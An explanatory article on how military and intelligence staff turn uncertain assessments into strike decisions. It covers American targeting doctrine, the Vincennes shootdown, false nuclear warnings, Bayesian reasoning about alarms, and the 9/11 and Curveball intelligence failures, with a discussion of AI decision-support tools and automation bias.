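# Military and intelligence decision-making under time pressure, secrecy and hierarchy, and what AI recommendations change

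## How an assessment becomes an order to strike

Military and intelligence decision-making is how armed forces and intelligence agencies form judgements about an adversary from incomplete information and act on them. The result may be a paper for a president on whether one state will invade another, or an order to fire a missile at a particular building. Intelligence analysts write threat assessments, which are judgements of what an adversary can do, intends to do or is doing now. Officers decide how to respond, with help from planners and lawyers. Analysts and officers often have little time, rely on evidence that few colleagues are allowed to see, and answer to superiors who control their careers. They also increasingly use software that recommends what to strike.

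Procedures differ by country. This section uses an invented example to illustrate the American ones, which are fairly well documented in public. In the example, an American intelligence database lists a fenced compound on the edge of a provincial town as an ammunition depot.

### From raw reports to a judgement

An assessment starts with a question, such as where an adversary's army keeps its artillery shells. Collectors gather satellite photographs, intercepted calls, informants' accounts and public records. Specialists translate, decrypt and interpret this material, and an all-source analyst, who may draw on every kind of it, combines the results. The evidence for a suspected depot might be a photograph of lorries at a loading ramp, a call in which a quartermaster mentions a delivery, and a report from an informant whose cousin guards the gate. None of this proves that the depot holds shells,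 so the analyst has to infer it and tell readers how sure to be.

American analysts express uncertainty under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive that separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that the judgement is true, and analysts express it in seven fixed bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) through "likely" (55 to 80 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the source material, the strength of the reasoning and the analyst's knowledge of the subject. Analysts must not state likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. A judgement on the depot might read: "The compound is likely an active ammunition store. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because the informant is untested and the photograph is two years old." The analyst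 should also set out plausible alternatives (perhaps the army has left and the town uses the sheds) and state any assumption used to fill a gap in the evidence.

Confidence levels are the weaker of the two instruments. In a paper completed in 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) found that most agencies used the same three levels, high, moderate and low, but disagreed about the criteria for each. All put most weight on the quality of the sources; some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate", and senior readers confused confidence with likelihood. The 2015 directive lists what confidence may rest on but doesn't say how to tell moderate from high, so an officer who reads "moderate confidence" about the depot can't tell from the phrase alone what standard the analyst applied.

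### Who may read the evidence

The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage its disclosure would do. A clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with information up to one of those levels. A cleared person may see a particular item only if their job requires it, a rule known as need to know. For the most sensitive material, agencies create compartments, which are subdivisions of classified information open only to people with a specific need to know.

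Suppose the intercepted call about the depot is in one compartment, the informant's account in another, and the photograph in an ordinary Secret file. The analyst may have seen all three, while the officer who plans the strike may see only the photograph and two sentences of judgement. The directive requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. Readers outside a compartment have to rely on that description because they can't see the sources themselves.

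### From a judgement to a target

A judgement about the depot does not yet make it a target. The targeting cycle runs from the commander's aims through finding, checking and approving a target to the strike and the review of its effects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine on the subject, divides the cycle into six phases. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in September 2024 and April 2026, so details may have changed, but the 2018 edition is the latest that the public can read, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report.

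In the first phase, the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, sets objectives, such as silencing the adversary's artillery within a week. In the second, specialists called targeteers study the artillery as a system of guns, crews, radars, roads and ammunition. They ask how much losing the depot would hurt the adversary and how soon the adversary could replace it. If the depot looks like a promising target, they open an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, planning and legal information on the site. Imagery analysts compare the photographs with the description, and certified staff measure the exact points where weapons should land. A separate 230-page Pentagon manual covers this stage. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, points out its warning in bold type that careless target development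 can, in extreme cases, do the country strategic harm.

Two checks follow, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies outside the command examine what the site is used for and how uncertain that is. The commander may skip this step, and an unfavourable answer does not limit the commander's authority to strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for sites with a high risk of mistaken identity or a possible civilian use, since vetting every target would overstretch the agencies. Validation, usually done by a board, checks that the proposed target is what its folder describes and may lawfully be struck. Under the doctrine, the board's task is to confirm that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when force is allowed). The legal answer depends on whether the sheds still hold shells, but the board works largely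 from what others have put in the folder.

If the depot passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if a strike must meet conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Staff also keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places, but it helps only those that somebody has recorded.

Much of the analyst's caution can be lost when an assessment becomes an entry on a target list. The analyst may have written "likely, with moderate confidence," but a site is either on the list or not. The Joint Chiefs ask for "sufficient" intelligence to meet operational and legal requirements, without giving a percentage. Even a strict standard leaves errors when lists are long. If a commander approved 1,000 targets and each had a 95 percent chance of being correctly identified, about 50 would be misidentified.

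Military lawyers advise throughout, and the depot has to meet two legal tests. First, it must be a military objective, which means that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Sheds full of shells qualify, but not if the army emptied them last spring and the town moved its grain market in, even if the database still lists them as a depot. Second, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. To judge this, staff in the third phase choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage. If the estimate exceeds a limit set for the region, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

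In the fourth phase, planners put the depot on a prioritised list with many other sites. The commander approves, rejects or amends the list, normally after a briefing that summarises the plan, and orders then go to the units. In the fifth phase, a ship's crew, perhaps hundreds of kilometres away, loads the coordinates and fires. In the sixth phase, analysts assess the damage.

These orders travel down the chain of command, from the President and the Secretary of Defense through regional and operational commanders to the unit that fires. Each officer answers to the one above. The following shows roughly who can see the evidence about the depot and who can stop the strike.

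| Who | What they normally see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| All-source analyst | The reports, as far as compartments allow | Lower the stated likelihood or press for a corrected database entry |
| Targeteer, imagery analyst | The target folder and photographs | Hold the site back from the candidate list |
| Vetting agency, if consulted | The folder and the agency's own files | Warn the commander, who may still go ahead |
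| Validation board | The folder and the commander's guidance | Keep the site off the target lists |
| Military lawyer | The folder, the rules of engagement, the damage estimate | Advise against the strike |
| Joint force commander | A prioritised list and a briefing | Remove the site or cancel the strike |
| Launch crew | An order and coordinates | Query the order, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful |

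The analyst knows the evidence best but does not decide whether to strike. The crew has a legal duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order but seldom has the information to recognise one.

### When there are no days to plan

The depot will not move, so staff can handle it by deliberate targeting, which they plan over days or longer. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel and may be gone in twenty minutes. The staff must find the launcher, fix its position, track it, validate it as a target, choose a weapon, engage it, and assess the result. The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standards of diligence as in deliberate targeting but accept that officers may know less about the target before they fire. One aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete nearly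 the whole sequence, with a much shorter approval process. Because time is short, the doctrine calls for deciding as much as possible beforehand, including which targets justify haste and how much risk to civilians and friendly forces the commander will accept.

Planned targets go through the same steps on the day of the strike, to confirm earlier decisions. This is a last chance to notice market stalls in the depot's yard, if a sensor is covering it and somebody has time to study the picture.

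In air defence, the time available to decide depends on the incoming weapon. A short-range ballistic missile is in flight for minutes, and a sea-skimming missile may leave a ship's crew a minute or less after it crosses the horizon. That is too little time to compile a target folder. Operators use a contact's speed, course, height and identification signals to judge whether it is hostile, often after a computer has sorted the contacts on their screen.

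### Where an AI recommendation enters

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and makes recommendations. A recommendation is any output that a person is asked to accept or reject, such as a target, an assessment, a ranking or a plan. In the depot's case, software could pick out the lorries in the photograph, propose the compound as a target, rank it against others or suggest a weapon. Officials interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* said the Maven Smart System, the American military's main software of this kind, comes between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. They said work on target lists that once took staff hours now took minutes.

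Commanders present such systems as aids. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", wrote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, in a post reproduced in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). However, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025), which studies the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023, argues that software which identifies, selects and nominates targets can constrain human judgement well before the final approval. American doctrine may also be changing. NDTV reports that the April 2026 revision has a chapter on future systems in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor them, though a Pentagon official maintained that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

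How much a recommendation adds depends on its inputs. If the software proposes the depot as a target because the database lists a depot, the recommendation adds no new information about the sheds. An officer who treats the database entry and the recommendation as two confirmations has counted the same evidence twice.

That officer would be open to automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. An example of the second is approving the strike because the screen shows no warning about the grain market. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. An officer annoyed by last week's false alarm, for example, might ignore the software's correct warning about the market. Calibration is the match between how far people trust a source and how often it is right. Well-calibrated officers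 rely heavily on a system that is right nine times in ten, and hardly at all on one that is right half the time.

### Why haste, secrecy and rank persist

Time pressure, secrecy and hierarchy make the depot's file harder to check, but armed forces have reasons to keep all three. Delay can get people killed when a launcher is about to fire, and even a fixed site loses value as a target once the adversary has time to empty it. Secrecy protects the informant and the cousin at the gate, whom the adversary might well kill if the informant's report circulated widely, and it keeps the intercepted telephone line in use. Hierarchy lets one commander see that a friendly patrol is due to pass the depot at the hour of the strike. It also makes a named person, under the control of an elected government, answerable if the sheds turn out to have held grain.

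## Deciding in minutes or seconds

A staff with days to plan can list several ways of attacking a depot and compare them, but a ship's captain with an unidentified aircraft four minutes away has no time for that. People in the captain's position mostly take the first workable option that comes to mind. Experienced people often do this well, but it can also fail badly, and the US Navy has a nearly second-by-second record of one such failure.

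### The first workable option

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a study for the US Army, drew on interviews with 26 fire officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. The officers described difficult incidents. Most didn't feel that they had made decisions, but the researchers identified 156 moments at which an officer could have done something else. At 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually suited it. Officers compared options at only 18, and eight of those came from one fire, which burned for almost a week at an oil pumping station.

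Klein explains this with the recognition-primed decision model. The commander first matches the scene to a known pattern, using cues such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof underfoot. The pattern suggests what to aim for, what should happen next and what to try first. The commander then imagines carrying out that action at this scene. If the imagined action works, the commander orders it. If it nearly works, the commander adjusts it, and if it fails, the commander imagines the next option.

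In one case a woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, on the supports of a road sign. The commander first thought of a standard rescue harness, but it fastened at the front and she was lying face down. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason, tried to think of another way to use it, and then remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind. This took less than a minute. The belt was too big and she slid out of it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised afterwards that a rope tied to her wrists would have been better, so the method had quickly given him a workable option but not the best one.

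The pattern also helps people notice that they have misread a situation. Another officer sprayed what looked like the heart of a house fire, but the water had little effect, and the house grew very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and his colleagues thought he had noticed that the combination of heat, quiet and ineffective water didn't fit an ordinary house fire.

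The study relied on commanders' memories, and the researchers often had to suggest the alternatives themselves. They studied how commanders decide but didn't test how often they are right. According to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* on Gary Klein's website, the model's most critical claim is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first. Klein and colleagues tested this in 1995 with chess players, whose first ideas were much better than random legal moves. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues reported in 1996 that naval officers interviewed about incidents aboard air-defence cruisers had also relied mostly on recognition and rarely compared options.

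Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, worked with Klein to find out when such judgement deserves trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Firefighters often meet both, since fire follows physical laws and they can see within a minute whether the water is working. Air-defence crews meet them less well, because adversaries disguise their aircraft, real attacks are rare, and a crew that warns off an approaching aircraft may never learn what its pilot intended.

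### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combined its radar, computers and displays, had recorded the aircraft's track on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's testimony in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

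The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when the Airbus took off. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners and warplanes shared. The crew had not seen combat before that day.

Aircraft carry transponders, which send a code in response to a radio signal. Flight 655 sent code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use, while only military aircraft use Mode II. The table gives Iranian time and distances in nautical miles.

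| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | First contact at 47 miles, Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet and climbing | The identification supervisor has checked the airline timetable; the flight is 27 minutes late |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | The first radio warning goes out |
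| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | The supervisor reports a Mode II code and a possible F-14; a gun jams |
| 10:21 | About 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its superiors that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away; one man calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire; some operators later recall a descent |
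| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, then 14 miles, 12,000 feet | The captain's air-defence adviser hears repeated reports of falling altitude; the captain decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots at launch | Several operators recall 6,000 to 8,000 feet; one recalls 445 knots |

The aircraft climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor.

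The F-14 report probably began with a setting on the equipment that queried aircraft transponders. When the supervisor selected a contact on his screen, the equipment kept listening for replies from the contact's original distance unless he moved the setting by hand. He left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Radio signals travelled unusually far in that day's weather, so the Mode II code could have come from a military aircraft parked at the airfield. The crew knew that Iranian F-14s had used that code, and someone tagged the track "F-14" on the large display.

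The altitude error is harder to explain. The sailor who passed information about contacts over the internal voice circuit reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. By the end he was shouting. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the sailor read out the shrinking distance and his listeners took it for altitude. Other crew members also remembered a descent, but they may have got the idea from the same voice circuit. One man remembered 7,800 feet, a height the aircraft passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

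Like Klein's fire officers, the crew had matched the contact to a known pattern, in this case an F-14 attack, but unlike those officers they were little affected by evidence against it. The large displays couldn't show altitude, so an officer had to read it from a small panel at his console. General George Crist, who reviewed the report as head of US Central Command, pointed out that the captain's air-defence adviser had such a panel directly in front of him. The adviser relied instead on what the sailors were saying, because he had worked with them and trusted them.

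The reviewers disagreed about how much this mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied on Aegis data alone, and Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and that the captain had to treat an unidentified contact as hostile until somebody proved otherwise. On that reasoning, the pilot could have done little to show that his aircraft was harmless except answer the radio or turn away. But he was busy with his climb and with air traffic control and was probably not listening to the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

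People aboard a nearby frigate, USS Sides, interpreted the same contact differently. Two of them recalled thinking it was a pilgrimage flight and telling an officer, who didn't remember hearing this. Their captain judged it no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, it was emitting no radar signals and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He had less reason to fear it, since it was heading for the Vincennes, but his judgement shows that the Vincennes crew could have reached a different conclusion from the available evidence.

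The official record doesn't support some later accounts of the shooting, which describe people overruling a correct machine. Crowe stated that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to people. It supplied a climbing track and a transponder code that either an airliner or a fighter might send, so the crew had no identification by Aegis to reject. The people who mattered most to the decision also didn't look at the numbers. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) nevertheless says that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew failed to recognise this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further and treats the case as algorithm aversion.

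The official record has its own weaknesses. Fogarty had no wreckage or flight recorder from Iran, and the published text omits many passages. The ship's warnings gave its position as international waters, but *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places the pursuit of the gunboats in Iranian waters. It was published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' recollections. Crowe's first public account was also wrong. He had described the aircraft as diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and slower.

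### False warnings of nuclear attack

Nuclear warning officers also have only minutes to decide, since a missile launched from the Soviet Union would have reached the United States in about half an hour, and one from a submarine sooner. On 9 November 1979, data from a test exercise got into the live system, and screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the President's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles and found no launches.

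On 3 June 1980, displays at the bomber command in Nebraska showed two missiles from submarines, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. This time officers had reason to doubt the displays, because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. The sensors again showed no missiles. A failing computer chip, which cost less than a dollar, had been replacing zeros in routine messages with other digits. The fault came back three days later.

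On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In later interviews, he said that he distrusted the new system and didn't expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radar showed no missiles, but it couldn't have detected any until several minutes after launch. The satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines. Petrov said he had put his odds of being right at about even. He had no authority to launch missiles, but his report shaped what his superiors believed.

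### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule shows why an alarm from a very good system can still be false most of the time. It starts from the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is before any new evidence arrives. For an attack warning, the rule is:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)]

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given occasion is 1 in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of occasions without one. In a million occasions there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,900 occasions. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms would be real, so when an officer hears one, the chance of an attack is about 9 percent.

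Further evidence can change this estimate quickly. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also gives a warning, the chance of a real attack rises to about 99 percent. If it gives no warning when it should have detected the missiles, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. This is why the sensor checks of 1979 and 1980 were so valuable. A second display fed by the same faulty chip adds almost no evidence, and neither does a second sailor repeating what he heard on the voice circuit.

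Petrov's argument about the number of missiles fits the same rule. Suppose that only 1 attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing five missiles would then cut the odds of an attack by a factor of 50, from 9 percent to about 0.2 percent. These figures are invented, and the argument depends on the assumption that a real attack would rarely begin with so few missiles. It would have failed if the United States had launched a small strike to destroy Soviet command posts before the main attack.

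The result also depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody can measure for nuclear war. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, the same alarm would be correct about 91 percent of the time. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with the United States were very bad.

A crew can also easily choose the wrong base rate. Fogarty reported that American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the Vincennes fired. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to airliners. A crew with those figures in mind would reasonably expect an unidentified contact to be military. But the Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on a ship had been in February, so none of the 125 challenges had involved a confirmed attack. On that record, an attack would have been improbable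 even if the contact had been correctly identified as an F-14. The gun battle made an attack more likely, since Iranian fighters had also flown during a sea battle in April.

### How sure an officer needs to be

A 9 percent chance of attack may be too little to justify one response and plenty to justify another. Let p be the probability of an attack, M the cost of failing to respond to a real one (a miss), and F the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when:

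p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, an officer should act only if the chance of a real threat is above 10 percent. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. Starting bomber engines uses fuel and carries some risk of alarming the other side, so it makes sense even on weak evidence. Launching nuclear missiles at a country that hasn't attacked would be a catastrophe, and waiting is less dangerous if missile submarines would survive to retaliate. The threshold for launching should therefore be extremely high.

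The Navy had lowered its threshold for using force before the Vincennes fired. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. Crowe wrote that the revised rules commanders received afterwards stressed that they didn't have to wait for someone to shoot at them. The change reduced the risk that a ship would be hit without defending itself, but it also made a mistaken shooting more likely.

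A rough count of lives suggests how sure the captain might have needed to be before firing. If the contact was either an attacker that would kill 37 sailors, as on the Stark, or an airliner with 290 people aboard, he should have been about 89 percent sure. If an attack would have killed 300 sailors, about 49 percent would have been enough. A captain has no time for this calculation, and his rules made defending the ship his primary responsibility. Still, treating every unidentified contact as hostile sets a much lower threshold than either of these.

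### The case for speed

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and Air Force colonel, made the best-known argument for deciding faster than the enemy. He described fighting as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Orienting means making sense of what one sees, using experience and new information. Boyd argued that a side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has understood the last change, so the opponent's responses become late and confused. He presented this in briefings such as *Patterns of Conflict*, drawing on military history and on air combat in Korea. American F-86 pilots had done well in Korea against MiG-15s that could climb faster and fly higher, and he credited the F-86's better view and quicker controls. The Americans were also generally better trained, so it is unclear how much of their success came from completing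 the loop faster.

Boyd gave orientation a central place in his loop, so people who cite him for speed alone leave out much of his argument. A side that has misread the situation gains little by acting on the mistake sooner. His argument also assumes an opponent, so acting faster gives a captain no advantage over an airliner that isn't fighting him.

Experiments give some reason to worry about the accuracy of quick decisions. In two studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed, people trained in methodical ways of deciding did better when they had enough time, but no better when time was short. Another researcher found that time pressure made people worse at applying their own rules. In a 1987 experiment, Giora Keinan threatened some students with electric shocks while they solved problems. They searched less systematically than students who faced no threat, and more often answered before looking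 at all the alternatives. Officers have far more practice than students, and Klein's work suggests that experience partly makes up for lost time. But it does so only in situations people have had a chance to learn, and they get that chance with many kinds of house fire but with very few real attacks on a ship.

Speed has military value, as the attack on the Stark showed, but that value depends on what becomes faster. Crowe pointed out that Aegis's long-range radar normally gives a crew more time to think, though this advantage shrank when the ship was so close to an airfield. Training people to fire quickly gives them less time to think. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 2003, American Patriot missile crews trained this way shot down coalition aircraft, killing three people.

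Extra time helps only if someone uses it to check the information behind the decision. The captain of the USS Vincennes had planned to fire on the aircraft at 20 miles but waited roughly a minute and a half longer, partly because it was emitting no radar signals. The crew sent more radio warnings during that time, but his air-defence adviser never glanced at the aircraft's altitude on the panel in front of him.

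## What secrecy does to evidence and confidence

The air-defence adviser on the Vincennes had the evidence within sight, but people who work with secret intelligence often can't check theirs, because it is in a compartment closed to them or because they don't know it exists. The public records of two American failures are detailed enough to trace how secrecy affected particular judgements: the search for two al-Qaeda members before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the 2002 estimate that Iraq had biological weapons.

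### Facts kept apart

In January 2000, American intelligence agencies tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar to a gathering in Kuala Lumpur, then lost him in Bangkok. The CIA knew that he had a US visa. In March it learned that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Both men became hijackers in the 9/11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report describes how officials missed several chances to look for them.

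One chance came on 11 June 2001, when an FBI analyst and a CIA analyst, whom the commissioners call "Jane" and "Dave", visited FBI agents in New York. The agents were investigating the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen. Jane showed them surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur and asked whether they recognised a suspect. The agents asked why the people in the photographs had been followed, a question that those in the room could have answered by combining what they knew.

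| Who | What they knew | Why they didn't put it together |
|---|---|---|
| Jane, FBI analyst | Intercepts from the National Security Agency (NSA) linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East | The reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission |
| Dave, CIA analyst | Mihdhar had a US visa and had planned to visit New York; Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles; an informant had placed Mihdhar with Khallad, who helped direct the Cole bombing | He believed he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information, and nobody asked what he knew |
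| FBI agents | The suspected facility, from their work on earlier embassy bombings | They had no way to connect it with the man in the photograph |

Two days later Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

In late August another FBI analyst found the old cables, and the search for Mihdhar began. An agent on the Cole case asked to join it. Jane told him that he couldn't because of "the wall", the rules that separated intelligence work from criminal investigation, and that he had to destroy his copy of the search request. She had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have searched under the existing Cole case, and the NSA had already approved sharing its information with him. The search went instead to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and he had 30 days to start. Fear of breaking the secrecy rules had stopped people from sharing information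 and work that the rules allowed them to share.

*How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reform, argued that "need to know" assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. That assumption failed in June, when the New York agents were the people most likely to recognise the facility, but whoever restricted the intercepts had no reason to think of them. Officials also had little to gain by sharing, because they risked discipline or prosecution for passing on too much and faced no penalty for passing on too little.

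Compartments were only part of the problem. Several people in the CIA's own Bin Laden unit opened the March 2000 cable about Los Angeles and did nothing, partly because the officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work. The commissioners thought "connecting the dots" was too narrow a description of the problem, since nobody was in charge of the whole case. They believed a larger and different search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, but only with some luck.

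### One source that looked like several

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. They did so in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement, and relied heavily on reports of mobile laboratories that made the weapons. No such laboratories existed. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), from a presidential inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, traces the claim almost entirely to an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball.

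A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball, refused to let the Americans interview him, and passed his reports to Defense HUMINT, the part of the US Defense Intelligence Agency that collects information from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT distributed almost 100 of these reports. Its staff did not try to check whether he was truthful. They saw their job as passing the reports on and thought that analysts should judge them.

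The analysts grew more confident although they still relied mainly on the same man. In December 2000 they wrote that a single credible source suggested Iraq had made biological agents, but warned that they couldn't confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to make at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units. The estimate went to press days later, in early October.

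It attributed its claim about the laboratories to multiple sources. Three other people had mentioned mobile facilities, but each had supplied only one report. One of them took back his account in 2003. Another had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002 and sent out a notice, but it didn't withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the warning, and in July they began using the report again. Similarly, an analyst's note failed to reach the targeting database before the strike on a school in Minab in February 2026.

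Bayes' rule shows how much it matters whether sources are independent. Suppose analysts start with a 50 percent chance that the laboratories exist. A source of doubtful honesty would report them 70 percent of the time if they existed and 30 percent of the time if they didn't. One such source raises the probability to 70 percent. Four independent ones raise it to about 97 percent, which is 0.7⁴ ÷ (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴). A hundred reports from one man leave it close to 70 percent, because if he invented the first he could have invented the rest. The President's daily briefings made it easy to count one source several times, since a run of short items on one topic looked like confirmation even when every item came from the same person.

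Some officials had reasons to doubt Curveball. In May 2000 an American defence official working at the CIA met him and noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service handling him had said he didn't speak it. In 2001 that service reported that he was "out of control". In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. CIA weapons analysts knew about these warnings, but analysts at other agencies didn't see the messages about his behaviour.

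The strongest warning came at a lunch in the autumn of 2002. A representative of the service that handled Curveball told a CIA division chief that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this if anyone asked officially. The division chief said he passed this on to three CIA offices, including the one whose weapons analysts relied on Curveball. But he didn't think it very important, because he assumed other sources supported the case. He said he learned only in early 2003 how much the case depended on Curveball.

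The disagreement came into the open at a CIA meeting on 19 December. An operations officer argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst and played down the doubts in his summary. The inquiry found that criticism of Curveball became milder in writing and as it moved up the chain of command, an effect of rank discussed in the next section.

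Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003, after several days of trying to remove doubtful material from his speech. Nobody had told him of the doubts about Curveball. The division chief said he had warned both Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin. McLaughlin didn't remember this, and Tenet said the subject hadn't come up. Powell also used the report from the known fabricator. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice attended the meetings on the speech but didn't realise that this material came from the fabricator.

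Secrecy about sources explains only part of the error, because the CIA's own weapons analysts knew much of what was wrong with Curveball's account and still believed him. When satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he had described for the mobile laboratories, they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to mislead anyone studying the images. The inquiry mostly blamed their assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons, which led them to treat missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment. But secrecy helps explain why so few people elsewhere challenged the analysts.

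### The dissent in the estimate

In another part of the estimate, most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They relied mainly on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which could be used in centrifuges to enrich uranium. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) formally disagreed. It saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted the programme and thought the tubes were more likely meant for artillery rockets. The Energy Department shared INR's doubts about the tubes.

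INR was right about the tubes. They had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. Analysts in the majority had treated the rocket explanation as a cover story.

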